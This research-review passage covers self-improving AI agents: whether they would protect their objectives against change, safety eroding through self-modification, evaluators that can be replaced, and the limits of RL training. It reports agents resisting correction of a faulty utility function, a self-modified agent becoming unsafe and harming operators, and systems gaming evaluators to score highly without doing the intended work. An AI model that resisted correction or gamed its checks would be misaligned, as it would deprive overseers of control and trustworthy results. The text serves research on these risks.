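All six systems pursue objectives that people gave them. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed study improvement measured against a fixed, external standard, and their classification also takes the objective as given. A system that could revise its objective would have to judge the revision by some standard, and the dispute is over whether that standard must be the old objective.

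If people set the evaluator and the system cannot change it, progress may stop once the system has learned everything the evaluator can measure. This is one possible reason for the plateau in DGM-H. Letting the system edit the evaluator might improve the evaluator along with the system, or might only make it easier to satisfy. The three views differ on whether a system can take over its own evaluation and still have scores that measure what they were supposed to.

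None of the six systems retrained its foundation model in these experiments. Ren and colleagues treat changes to the model and changes to the surrounding scaffold as two separate routes to self-improvement. The scaffold route still depends heavily on the model. In STOP, the improver got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. This leaves open whether a model's abilities and habits limit what the system can reach or only determine where it starts.

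DGM-H writes Python, which can express any computable procedure, so in principle its search space includes every program. In practice, it searches only among the changes its foundation model proposes. Ren and colleagues note that foundation models drastically reduce the number of changes to consider. This narrowing may also explain why DGM-H, when free to invent any selection rule, repeatedly arrived at a formula from a 2002 paper.

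## Whether a system can change its own objective

None of the six systems from STOP to DGM-H could change its objective during a run, so their results don't show what a system would do if it could edit its objective. According to the best-known argument on the subject, it would keep the objective unchanged.

### Why an agent would keep its objective

An agent can judge a change to its objective only by the objective it already has. A future version with a different objective would work towards something else, which is usually worse by the current objective.

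*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone tries to change so that it also plays checkers. Suppose the robot has time for 100 games and its objective gives it one point for each game of chess. The new objective would still give one point for a game of chess but two for a game of checkers, so the changed robot would play only checkers.

| Option | Games the robot would play | Points under the present objective | Points under the new objective |
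|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective | 100 of chess | 100 | 100 |
| Accept the change | 100 of checkers | 0 | 200 |

The robot decides by its present objective, so it compares 100 with 0 and refuses. The 200 points make no difference, because the robot does not yet count games of checkers.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that express their objectives, from change. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear in systems of any design unless people explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this drive "goal-content integrity" and gives it as an example of a general rule. As summarised by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, the rule is that agents will tend to adopt any subgoal that helps with almost any final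 goal in a wide range of environments.

The argument has exceptions. If the robot's owner will scrap it unless it accepts some change, refusing is worth nothing, and a compromise that leaves time for 30 games of chess is worth 30 points. Similar cases in *rational agents have universal drives* include a system short of money that accepts payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. *Instrumental convergence thesis (131-140)*, a set of reading notes, adds cases where storing a goal uses up resources or where an agent has preferences about its own goals. In all these cases, the agent gives up part of its objective, or changes how it is written, because it expects to do better by the old objective that way.

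The Gödel machine has this rule built in. Schmidhuber allows it to change its utility function, and even the target theorem that a rewrite must satisfy, but only if it can prove that the new versions are better according to the old ones. A chess robot built as a Gödel machine could not adopt the checkers objective, because it would have to prove that 0 is more than 100. It could adopt a formula that is faster to calculate and ranks all its options in the same order.

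Since every rewrite must pass this test, the original utility function governs all of them, even if the machine has deleted the code that contained it. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments the machine would achieve the highest utility by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and lose the ability to improve itself while still serving its objective perfectly.

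### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. They found that the argument holds for an agent that predicts the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function, but fails for two other kinds of agent that designers might easily build.

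In their model, every action has two parts. The agent makes a move in the world, and it also picks the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what real agents can do. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. The three kinds of agent calculate the value of an action differently:

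Hedonistic: value = E[u_next + γ × (future value if the present policy continues)]

Ignorant: value = E[u_now + γ × (future value if the present policy continues)]

Realistic: value = E[u_now + γ × (future value under the policy it switches to)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, u_now is the outcome's utility under the present utility function, and u_next is its utility under the function the agent has just chosen.

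Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a constant utility of x per step is worth 10x in total, and the agent averages 0.5 per step before the reset. After the reset, it would have no reason to choose good moves and would average only 0.1 by the original utility function.

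| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of resetting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Resets it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts the utility that its future self will report, so the reset gives it the highest possible score. In the worst case, it might then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and people could find it hard to stop it. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes it will keep playing as it does now. It therefore rates the options equally, and could reset its utility function or damage its own code by accident.

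For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would respond badly to just one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, this bad response makes the new policy's expected value lower than the old one's, so an optimal agent will never choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to make the same decisions faster.

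In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring worked on similar models, in which some of an agent's actions could replace its own program. They discussed a way of valuing the future that is equivalent to the realistic one. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself, but his proof left open whether other optimal policies might make harmful changes. Everitt and colleagues ruled that out for the situations an agent actually reaches, though a later policy might still be bad in situations that never arise.

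### What the theorem leaves unprotected

The theorem assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows in advance what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing the second assumption next. They also assume that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made.

Even a perfect realistic agent might tamper with the inputs to its utility function. The chess agent would not reset the function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report false wins. Ring and Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in another 2011 paper. In 2012 they studied environments that can change the agent, which the theorem also does not cover.

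The theorem does not cover most learning either. Everitt and colleagues do not count the updates of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as self-modification, because they treat the learning rule as part of a single policy that the agent follows throughout. The theorem applies only to changes that the agent would have to choose. When a training rule adjusts a model's weights after every batch of tasks, the model cannot block the change.

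When an agent does protect its objective, its designers may not welcome the result. If they made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. An agent may also discard other parts of its design while keeping its present objective. If it was meant to learn its utility function gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because any later version would be worse by its present standard. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

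A more basic objection is that a trained system may never have held the stated objective. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the first utility function and tacitly assume that it captures what people want. Engineers can write a utility function into a theoretical agent, but training only rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that in every practice game, the player who won had also captured the most pieces. A system trained to win might then learn to pursue captures instead. If it later gained the ability to rewrite itself and valued the future realistically, it would protect that goal and resist engineers who tried to make it care about winning.

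Omohundro strengthens this objection by arguing that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. A system that started with a loose set of trained habits might therefore settle on a definite goal during self-improvement and then defend it. Its designers would not have chosen the goal or when the system settled on it.

It is uncertain whether today's foundation models pursue anything as definite as a utility function. Experiments have instead measured how agents behave when people give them written values, and whether their safe behavior lasts. Over many rounds of self-modification, a value might persist or erode by accident, or the system might choose another to replace it.

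### Values that people hold in place

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether a short statement of values affects how an agent changes itself over time. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program and its own tools over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Each session began with the code saved in the previous one, but the agent had no memory of earlier conversations.

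The team wrote four statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement tells the agent to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, and the "conservation" statement tells it to reuse proven approaches. The other two express self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, some agents read a statement that they had no values, and others read an irrelevant text of similar length as a placebo. The team ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square and playing a difficult form of Tetris.

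They compared scores using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run with a given statement beats a run without values, minus the chance that it loses. Across all six tasks, the delta was +0.38 for openness and −0.27 for conservation. Self-transcendence also did somewhat worse than no values (−0.16), while self-enhancement (+0.08) and the placebo (−0.06) made no clear difference. Compared directly with conservation, openness had a delta of +0.58, equivalent to winning about 79% of pairings.

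The statements also changed the programs. One task was to draw a polygon around some points on a map and leave out others. All the openness agents ended up with programs that search freely over small cells or use graph cuts, while all the conservation agents kept a simpler search that works column by column. In Tetris, the openness programs averaged 402 lines and the conservation programs 197. Programs written under different values were similar after the first session and became less alike later.

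The openness and conservation statements are each under 140 words, so a small prior set by the designer had a large and lasting effect. The effect depended on how much the agents could edit. In the game 2048, average scores for the different statements spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agents could rewrite the whole program, but only 0.70 when the team fixed the game-playing engine and let the agents adjust its settings.

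In these runs, however, the values persisted because people had designed the loop to restore the original statement before every session. The main experiment therefore could not test whether an agent would have kept it.

### Safety that erodes by accident

A system can lose a value without any decision to remove it if nothing preserves that value. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this "misevolution" and looks for it in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

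Absolute-Zero is a method in which a model changes its own weights by inventing coding tasks and training itself to solve them. Researchers tested several models trained this way, and all had become less safe. When they trained two models themselves for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. This can happen even if the self-made training data contains nothing openly harmful. For one model, a short course of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

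A change in memory alone could have a similar effect. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds working on real software problems and writing down strategies that helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in view, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

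In a customer service simulation, the agent remained safe for dozens of rounds, then abruptly became unsafe at round 60. According to its logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues found the same pattern with memories they wrote by hand. Leading models given these memories acted against the interests of users or their own operators in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without them. Because the team selected the cases, these figures are better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it would.

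The workflow experiment shows how a change meant to improve a system's coding can also make it less safe. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that writes three answers and selects the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, including more complete malicious programs. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

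The loops improved performance on tasks, and refusing harmful requests did not help with that. None of the systems deliberately dropped its safety habits. In this respect they resemble the ignorant agent, which makes changes without considering how they will affect its later behaviour. But refusing harmful requests is a habit rather than an objective, so a system could lose it while keeping the same objective.

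A program can also become unsafe even when the model that edits it does not change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, used fixed foundation models to make programs cheaper to run. The programs had to check permissions before actions such as opening a file. Every program started out correct, and in the first study each new version had to pass a full set of tests.

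One typical optimisation was to store the answer to a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed. This was safe at first. After four rounds, the team introduced a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Those optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to miss work they were permitted to do, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs, which checked permission every time, also all remained correct.

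The selection rule determined whether the failure lasted. In 48 further runs using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, the loop could choose any program in its archive. When it relied on scores recorded before the new permission arrived, it kept unsafe programs through round 100 in 22 runs, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When it retested the stored programs and chose by the new results, it picked a program that passed the new tests in all 48 runs. Six of those 48 programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, so the new tests also had gaps.

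A second common rule keeps the current program when every proposed replacement fails. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements had failed, this rule left the unsafe program running, while going back to the original program restored safety in all 14.

The programs could become more efficient without becoming less safe. When the team fully tested each candidate, or went back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, the programs in their main study ended up fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. Safety persisted in these runs because a part of the loop that the system could not edit kept enforcing it, as happened with the values in the main experiment by Liang and colleagues.

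### Values that the agent may rewrite

The nearest test of deliberate change is a follow-up by Liang and colleagues on the polygon task. They let the agent edit its value statement in every session and carry the new version forward, while its safety rules stayed fixed. These are the average final scores over ten runs:

| Starting statement | Statement fixed | Agent may revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
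| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Openness fell and conservation rose, the only two statistically significant changes. The agents did not protect the statements the way the chess robot protects its objective. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

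The starting statement still had some influence, since agents that began with conservation remained the lowest scorers, significantly below those that began with no values. But both extremes moved towards the score that the model reaches without any statement, so the agents may have been returning to the foundation model's default behaviour. In that case, they would have escaped one designer's prior by falling back on that of the people who trained the model.

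The extra length may also have contributed. The team reworded the openness statement in three ethical styles, and all three versions were longer than the original and scored lower, two of them significantly. But length cannot easily explain why conservation improved. The experiment covered only one task, and the team has not analysed the revised statements in detail, so it is hard to tell whether the agents adopted different values or just added so much practical advice that the original values mattered less.

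The revisions did not make the agents better overall. Openness worked best when the agent could not revise it. In another test, a research agent wrote new value statements based on papers about AI. These statements tended to be cautious, and on two tasks they brought no detectable gain over having no values. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values, at least if the aim is a higher score.

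This is weak evidence that a system can replace its own objective. The objective, a benchmark score, stayed the same throughout, and the value statements were advice on how to pursue it. An agent whose only objective is the score would keep that objective and freely revise the advice, just as a chess robot could change its favourite opening and still aim to win. Omohundro's prediction is about the objective itself, and none of these experiments gave an agent the chance to accept or refuse a change to its objective, so none recorded an agent deliberately replacing or defending it.

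## Whether the evaluator can be brought inside the loop

A self-improving system responds only to the evaluator's scores, whatever objective its designers have in mind. Designers usually keep the evaluator fixed, mainly because a system that can change the evaluator can change what counts as better. A second reason is that scores from different evaluators are hard to compare. If version 12 of a coding agent scores 60%, and version 13 scores 70% after the system rewrites the test, the agent may have improved or the test may have become easier.

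A fixed evaluator has drawbacks too. A benchmark can test how well a program reviews papers by comparing its verdicts with real decisions, but no benchmark can directly score a paper that a program has just written. Benchmarks also stop being useful once systems score near the maximum. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve alongside the agents it scores. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

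### One frozen evaluator at a time

The Red Queen Gödel Machine combines the editable code of DGM-H with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that holds task agents, evaluators, and a meta agent that can edit all of them. In one experiment, the workspace contains an agent that writes scientific papers and another that reviews them.

The search runs in epochs. In each one, a single frozen reviewer scores all the new papers, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, the anchor is 100 human-written papers, half accepted and half rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor. A reviewer that accepted everything would make the writer look excellent but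 would be right about only half the anchor papers.

To avoid promoting a reviewer that was merely lucky, the system ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy:

estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong)

Here "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts the evaluator gave on the anchor, and the Beta distribution shows how plausible each level of accuracy is given those counts. An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 gets an estimate of about 64%. One that is right 80 times out of 100 gets about 73%, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

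When a new reviewer takes over, its scores don't measure the same thing as the old reviewer's, so the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Iacob and colleagues call this selective erasure. The system keeps the papers and any scores from other sources, such as a program's test results. The new reviewer rescores old papers only when the search returns to the agent that wrote them. Because the intervals between possible replacements double, a run of 12,288 evaluations needs at most about 25,000 rescorings. When the team switched erasure off, outdated scores piled up and the system stopped replacing its reviewer.

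### How much the changing evaluator helped

The team compared the system with a similar search whose evaluator never changed. These are the results for the best agent from each search:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Replaceable evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks | Share of 28 unseen tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Share of 166 unseen tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
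| Writing scientific papers | Average acceptance rate from four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing Olympiad-level proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

In coding, ordinary tests still scored the agents, and the evolving code reviewer added another score. The agents solved 23 tasks instead of 21 on DeepSWE, and 119 instead of 116 on Polyglot. With one search per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

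The reviewer's verdicts also can't explain much of the DeepSWE gain. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and the last one took over only after the search had produced its best coder. The gain may instead have come from working on two jobs at once, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that both the coder and the reviewer used.

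The gain in paper writing is larger. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but without that reviewer the average acceptance rate is still 25.7% for the fixed-evaluator writer and 43.7% for the Red Queen writer. With about as much search as the fixed-evaluator writer took, the system had already found a writer that averaged 38.8% across the full panel. However, no human expert judged the papers, and the strictest reviewer, which used a prompt written by people, accepted only 5% of the best writer's papers.

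The proof results are weaker. The best proof writer took about four times as much search to find as its rival, and an agent found with less search only matched the rival's 3.73. One of the three graders had evolved together with the winning agent. The other two gave that agent an average of 4.03, compared with 4.08 for a human-designed proof-writing pipeline. The test had only 20 problems, so the system may have roughly matched the human design, but there is no sign that it did better.

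The framework can also change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In the robotics experiment, the team gradually added obstacles to the walking task. All five searches then produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without the obstacles.

The best evidence against a fixed evaluator comes from a test in which Iacob and colleagues turned off evaluator replacement in their paper-writing experiment. All 75 of the writer's validation papers ended up accepted, so the scores could no longer distinguish a good paper from a better one. The team reports that replacing the evaluator prevented this.

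### The standard one level up

The search changed the evaluators a great deal, adding procedures that no person had written. The proof grader started with an instruction to choose one of four labels but no advice on how. Its final version lists the steps that a proof needs, then checks whether the student has proved each one. The final DeepSWE reviewer applies each patch to a scratch copy of the code before judging it.

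The system could not change the anchor, the rule for replacing evaluators, the timing of the checkpoints, or the program that runs the scoring. Together, these fixed parts limit how far an evaluator can develop. If the system compares evaluators on all N anchor examples, each replacement must get at least one more example right than its predecessor, so there can be at most N replacements, or 100 with an anchor of 100 papers. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor confines evaluators to its way of separating good work from bad, and that evaluators can drift if the anchor is biased.

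The Red Queen system added a second source of pressure, intended to go beyond the anchor. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time the Red Queen system replaced a reviewer, it therefore collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. These rejections counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score. The search then found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones.

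That reviewer judged 80% of unseen human papers correctly, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The new rule also treats every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, regardless of quality. The system got past the anchor's limits here because people noticed a bias, judged it a fault, and wrote that judgement into the criterion.

In line with the regress argument, the system can replace its evaluator only by a standard that its designers supplied.

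### Systems that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers instead of using a separate evaluator, because human ability might limit an evaluator trained on human preferences. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each instruction, scored them, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had scored higher. Since the writer and the judge were the same model, training changed both. After three rounds, the model was better at following instructions and at judging answers, and it beat Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a public leaderboard.

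Self-grading works better on some tasks than others. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. In *RLSR* (2025), however, models that judged their own answers to number puzzles and integration problems did nearly as well as models trained with formal verification. Such problems are easier to check than to solve, since a model can, for example, check an integral by differentiating it.

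*Escher-Loop* (2026) describes a system that rates its own optimizers. It evolves one population of task agents and another of optimizers, which rewrite the task agents and one another. When two optimizers each produce a new task agent, the optimizer whose agent scores higher gains Elo points. The system therefore needs no separate evaluator for optimizers. But people supply the function that scores the task agents, and all the ratings depend on it.

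### The argument against a closed loop

A theorem from information theory appears to rule out lasting improvement in a system that relies on nothing but itself. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to models that train on their own output. The theorem is the data processing inequality:

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z_now)

X is whatever the system should learn about, such as how a disease responds to a drug. Z_now is the model's current state, and Z_next is its state after the next round of training. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The inequality holds if Z_next is computed only from Z_now and random numbers independent of X.

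Suppose X is one of eight equally likely rules, so identifying it takes 3 bits. The training data have ruled out four of them, which gives the model 1 bit. The model can write a million practice examples based on the four remaining rules and train a successor on them, but the successor will still have at most 1 bit, because the examples don't depend on which of the four rules is true.

The limit rises if the loop also receives an outside signal, S:

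I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z_now) + I(X; S | Z_now)

The last term is the information that S provides about X beyond what the model already has. If a real experiment eliminates two of the four remaining rules, it adds 1 bit, and the successor can have up to 2 bits.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output does best by becoming an exact copy. Any improvement must come from some other criterion, such as a filter that keeps only the correct answers.

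In practice, copying is imperfect and tends to lose variety. In the simplest case, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies. If diversity is measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, each generation loses 1/N of it on average. With ten samples per generation, about 12% of the original diversity remains after 20 generations. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

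Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, repeatedly trained distilgpt2, a small language model, on its own text. When the model always chose the most likely next word, its text lost variety. Random sampling preserved some variety, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Replacing a tenth of each training batch with real data largely prevented both problems.

### What counts as an outside signal

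According to Li and colleagues, an outside signal must affect which outputs the system keeps or reinforces, and must not be determined by the model's own current output. Human-written text is only one example of such a signal.

| Loop | Outside signal |
|---|---|
| A model trains on all its own text | None |
| A judge trains on its own earlier verdicts | None |
| A chess program plays against itself | The rules and the result of each game |
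| A model writes proofs | A proof checker |
| A model speeds up programs | Tests and measured running times |
| Escher-Loop | The function that scores task agents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The anchor and, in coding, the tests |

In the experiment in the second row, Li and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible. Li and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and give no figures, so the experiment shows how a judge can drift but not how often.

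The result may be compatible with the claim by Yuan and colleagues that self-rewarding models become better judges. They trained for only three rounds, and a judge may improve at first and drift later.

Li and colleagues conclude that an evaluator must remain stable rather than change freely along with the model. In one sense, the Red Queen system meets this requirement, since its evaluators can change only after a comparison with a fixed anchor. But stability alone is not enough. A frozen copy of the original model could stop a judge from drifting, but it contains nothing new, so it could not raise the total above the starting level.

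The outside contribution can shrink toward zero and still correct the model, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes its own output with data from a fixed outside source. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the model's original error remains after 99 rounds, when the outside share is also about 1%. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16, half of the original error never goes away. The error disappears in the long run only if the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first series. In a real system, the number of samples must also grow fast enough to prevent random errors from building up.

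This supports the view that the part of a system that comes from outside can shrink but not vanish. However, an outside signal is not necessarily a designer's prior. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system could read instruments and run experiments with almost no human involvement. Its designers might choose the first instruments but not the readings. The information argument therefore shows that a system must keep receiving information from outside itself, but not that this information must come from the evaluator its designers wrote.

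### Knowledge that computation makes usable

Models trained in closed loops do sometimes improve. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes maths questions and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, so the loop uses no answer key. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 42.6% to 48.9% on seven maths benchmarks.

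Voting can achieve this because the majority of several answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time, so training on majority answers can make single answers more accurate. But this training strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time and training will make the error worse.

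The benefits also did not last. In a 15-round experiment, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The average number of different correct solutions the model found in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined with all six methods tested. One of them was STaR, which relies on known answers, so an outside signal does not guarantee continued improvement either.

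The data processing inequality allows such early gains because it limits how much information a model contains, not how much of it the model can use. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n boxes, one of which contains a mark. The row as a whole reveals exactly where the mark is, but someone who has opened only b boxes knows, on average, this many bits about its position:

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

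With eight boxes, that is 0 bits before opening any, 2 bits after opening four, and 3 bits after opening seven, since the last box then needs no checking. The row stays the same throughout, so the searcher learns more only by opening more boxes.

Some researchers have built this distinction into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Computation can create this kind of information, although the data processing inequality rules out creating mutual information this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the premise that the standard measures assume unlimited computing power, so they are little help in judging whether transforming existing data can produce anything useful. It introduces "epiplexity",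 a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, as distinct from randomness the observer can't predict.

Chess and mathematics show how large the effect can be. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a set of axioms determines which theorems follow from it. A system that contains the rules or axioms therefore gains no mutual information about those moves or theorems by playing games or writing proofs, but it may become far more capable. A proof checker, which Li and colleagues count as an outside signal, can also be a short program that the system already contains. The checker must apply the rules correctly, even when the rest of the system would reach a different verdict.

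In these fields, a system could bring its evaluator inside the loop and keep improving for a long time, as long as its changes never damaged the evaluator. It could not do this for questions that its existing knowledge leaves open. For example, if the available evidence is consistent with several answers about how a new drug affects patients, reasoning alone cannot show which is right. Zenil and colleagues add that open-ended science is harder still, because the system must also help decide which tests would settle a question.

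### High scores for the wrong work

An evaluator can also fail without changing. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score from the evaluator without doing the intended work. The mismatch between the designers' test and their intention was part of their prior.

Moving the evaluator inside the loop changes where such gaps can appear. In the Red Queen system, a writer that exploits one reviewer's weakness may lose its advantage when another reviewer takes over. But the system also selects the reviewers, and they can exploit weaknesses in the anchor examples used to test them. The anchor for paper reviewers contained only human-written papers, so a reviewer could do well on it while being too generous to AI-written ones.

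Li and colleagues describe a judge that was meant to recognise correct solutions to problems in maths, code and logic but learned to recognise length and style instead. By accident, all the correct solutions in its training data came from a Gemini model, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a MiMo model, which wrote briefly. The judge's training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced set of solutions stopped improving, and its written reasoning still appeared to be about correctness.

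They argue that this happens because models tend to learn the simplest pattern that earns the reward, and length is simpler to detect than correctness. They support this with examples rather than proof. When they rebalanced the data so that length and style no longer predicted the right verdict, the judge's accuracy began to rise again. The training reward had given no sign of a problem, and the team found it only by checking the judge against measures that the loop did not use.

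## Whether the starting model limits what a system can reach

Most current self-improving systems start from a foundation model trained to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. These systems therefore get most of their prior from that text rather than from their designers.

DGM-H and similar systems leave the model's weights frozen, so results from them can't show whether further training would overcome these inherited limits. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on its own attempts at problems and rewards answers that pass an automatic check. If RLVR could teach a model solutions it could not have produced before, the model's starting point would matter less as training went on.

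### How the training works

One round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each answer, for example against a known result or a set of tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

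The adjusted model then writes the answers for the next round. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the comparison in step 3 is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

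This means that RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. If each attempt finds a solution with probability p, the chance of finding it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the starting model has a 0.1% chance of producing a solution on each attempt, the solution appears at least once in about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts and about 63% of groups of 1,000. If the chance is zero, the solution never appears, so no reward can reinforce it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that algorithms of this kind cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer.

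Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible next word some probability, so it could in principle write any finite text unless the sampling rules exclude unlikely words. Adjusting the weights for one answer also changes the probability of answers the model has not yet written. The dispute is therefore about whether RLVR makes it feasible for the model to find solutions so rare that it would practically never find them without that training.

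### Comparing models over hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. It treated the score from one attempt as a measure of a model's reliability, and pass@k for a large k as a measure of how many problems the model can solve at all. It tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

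In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Olympiad-level maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

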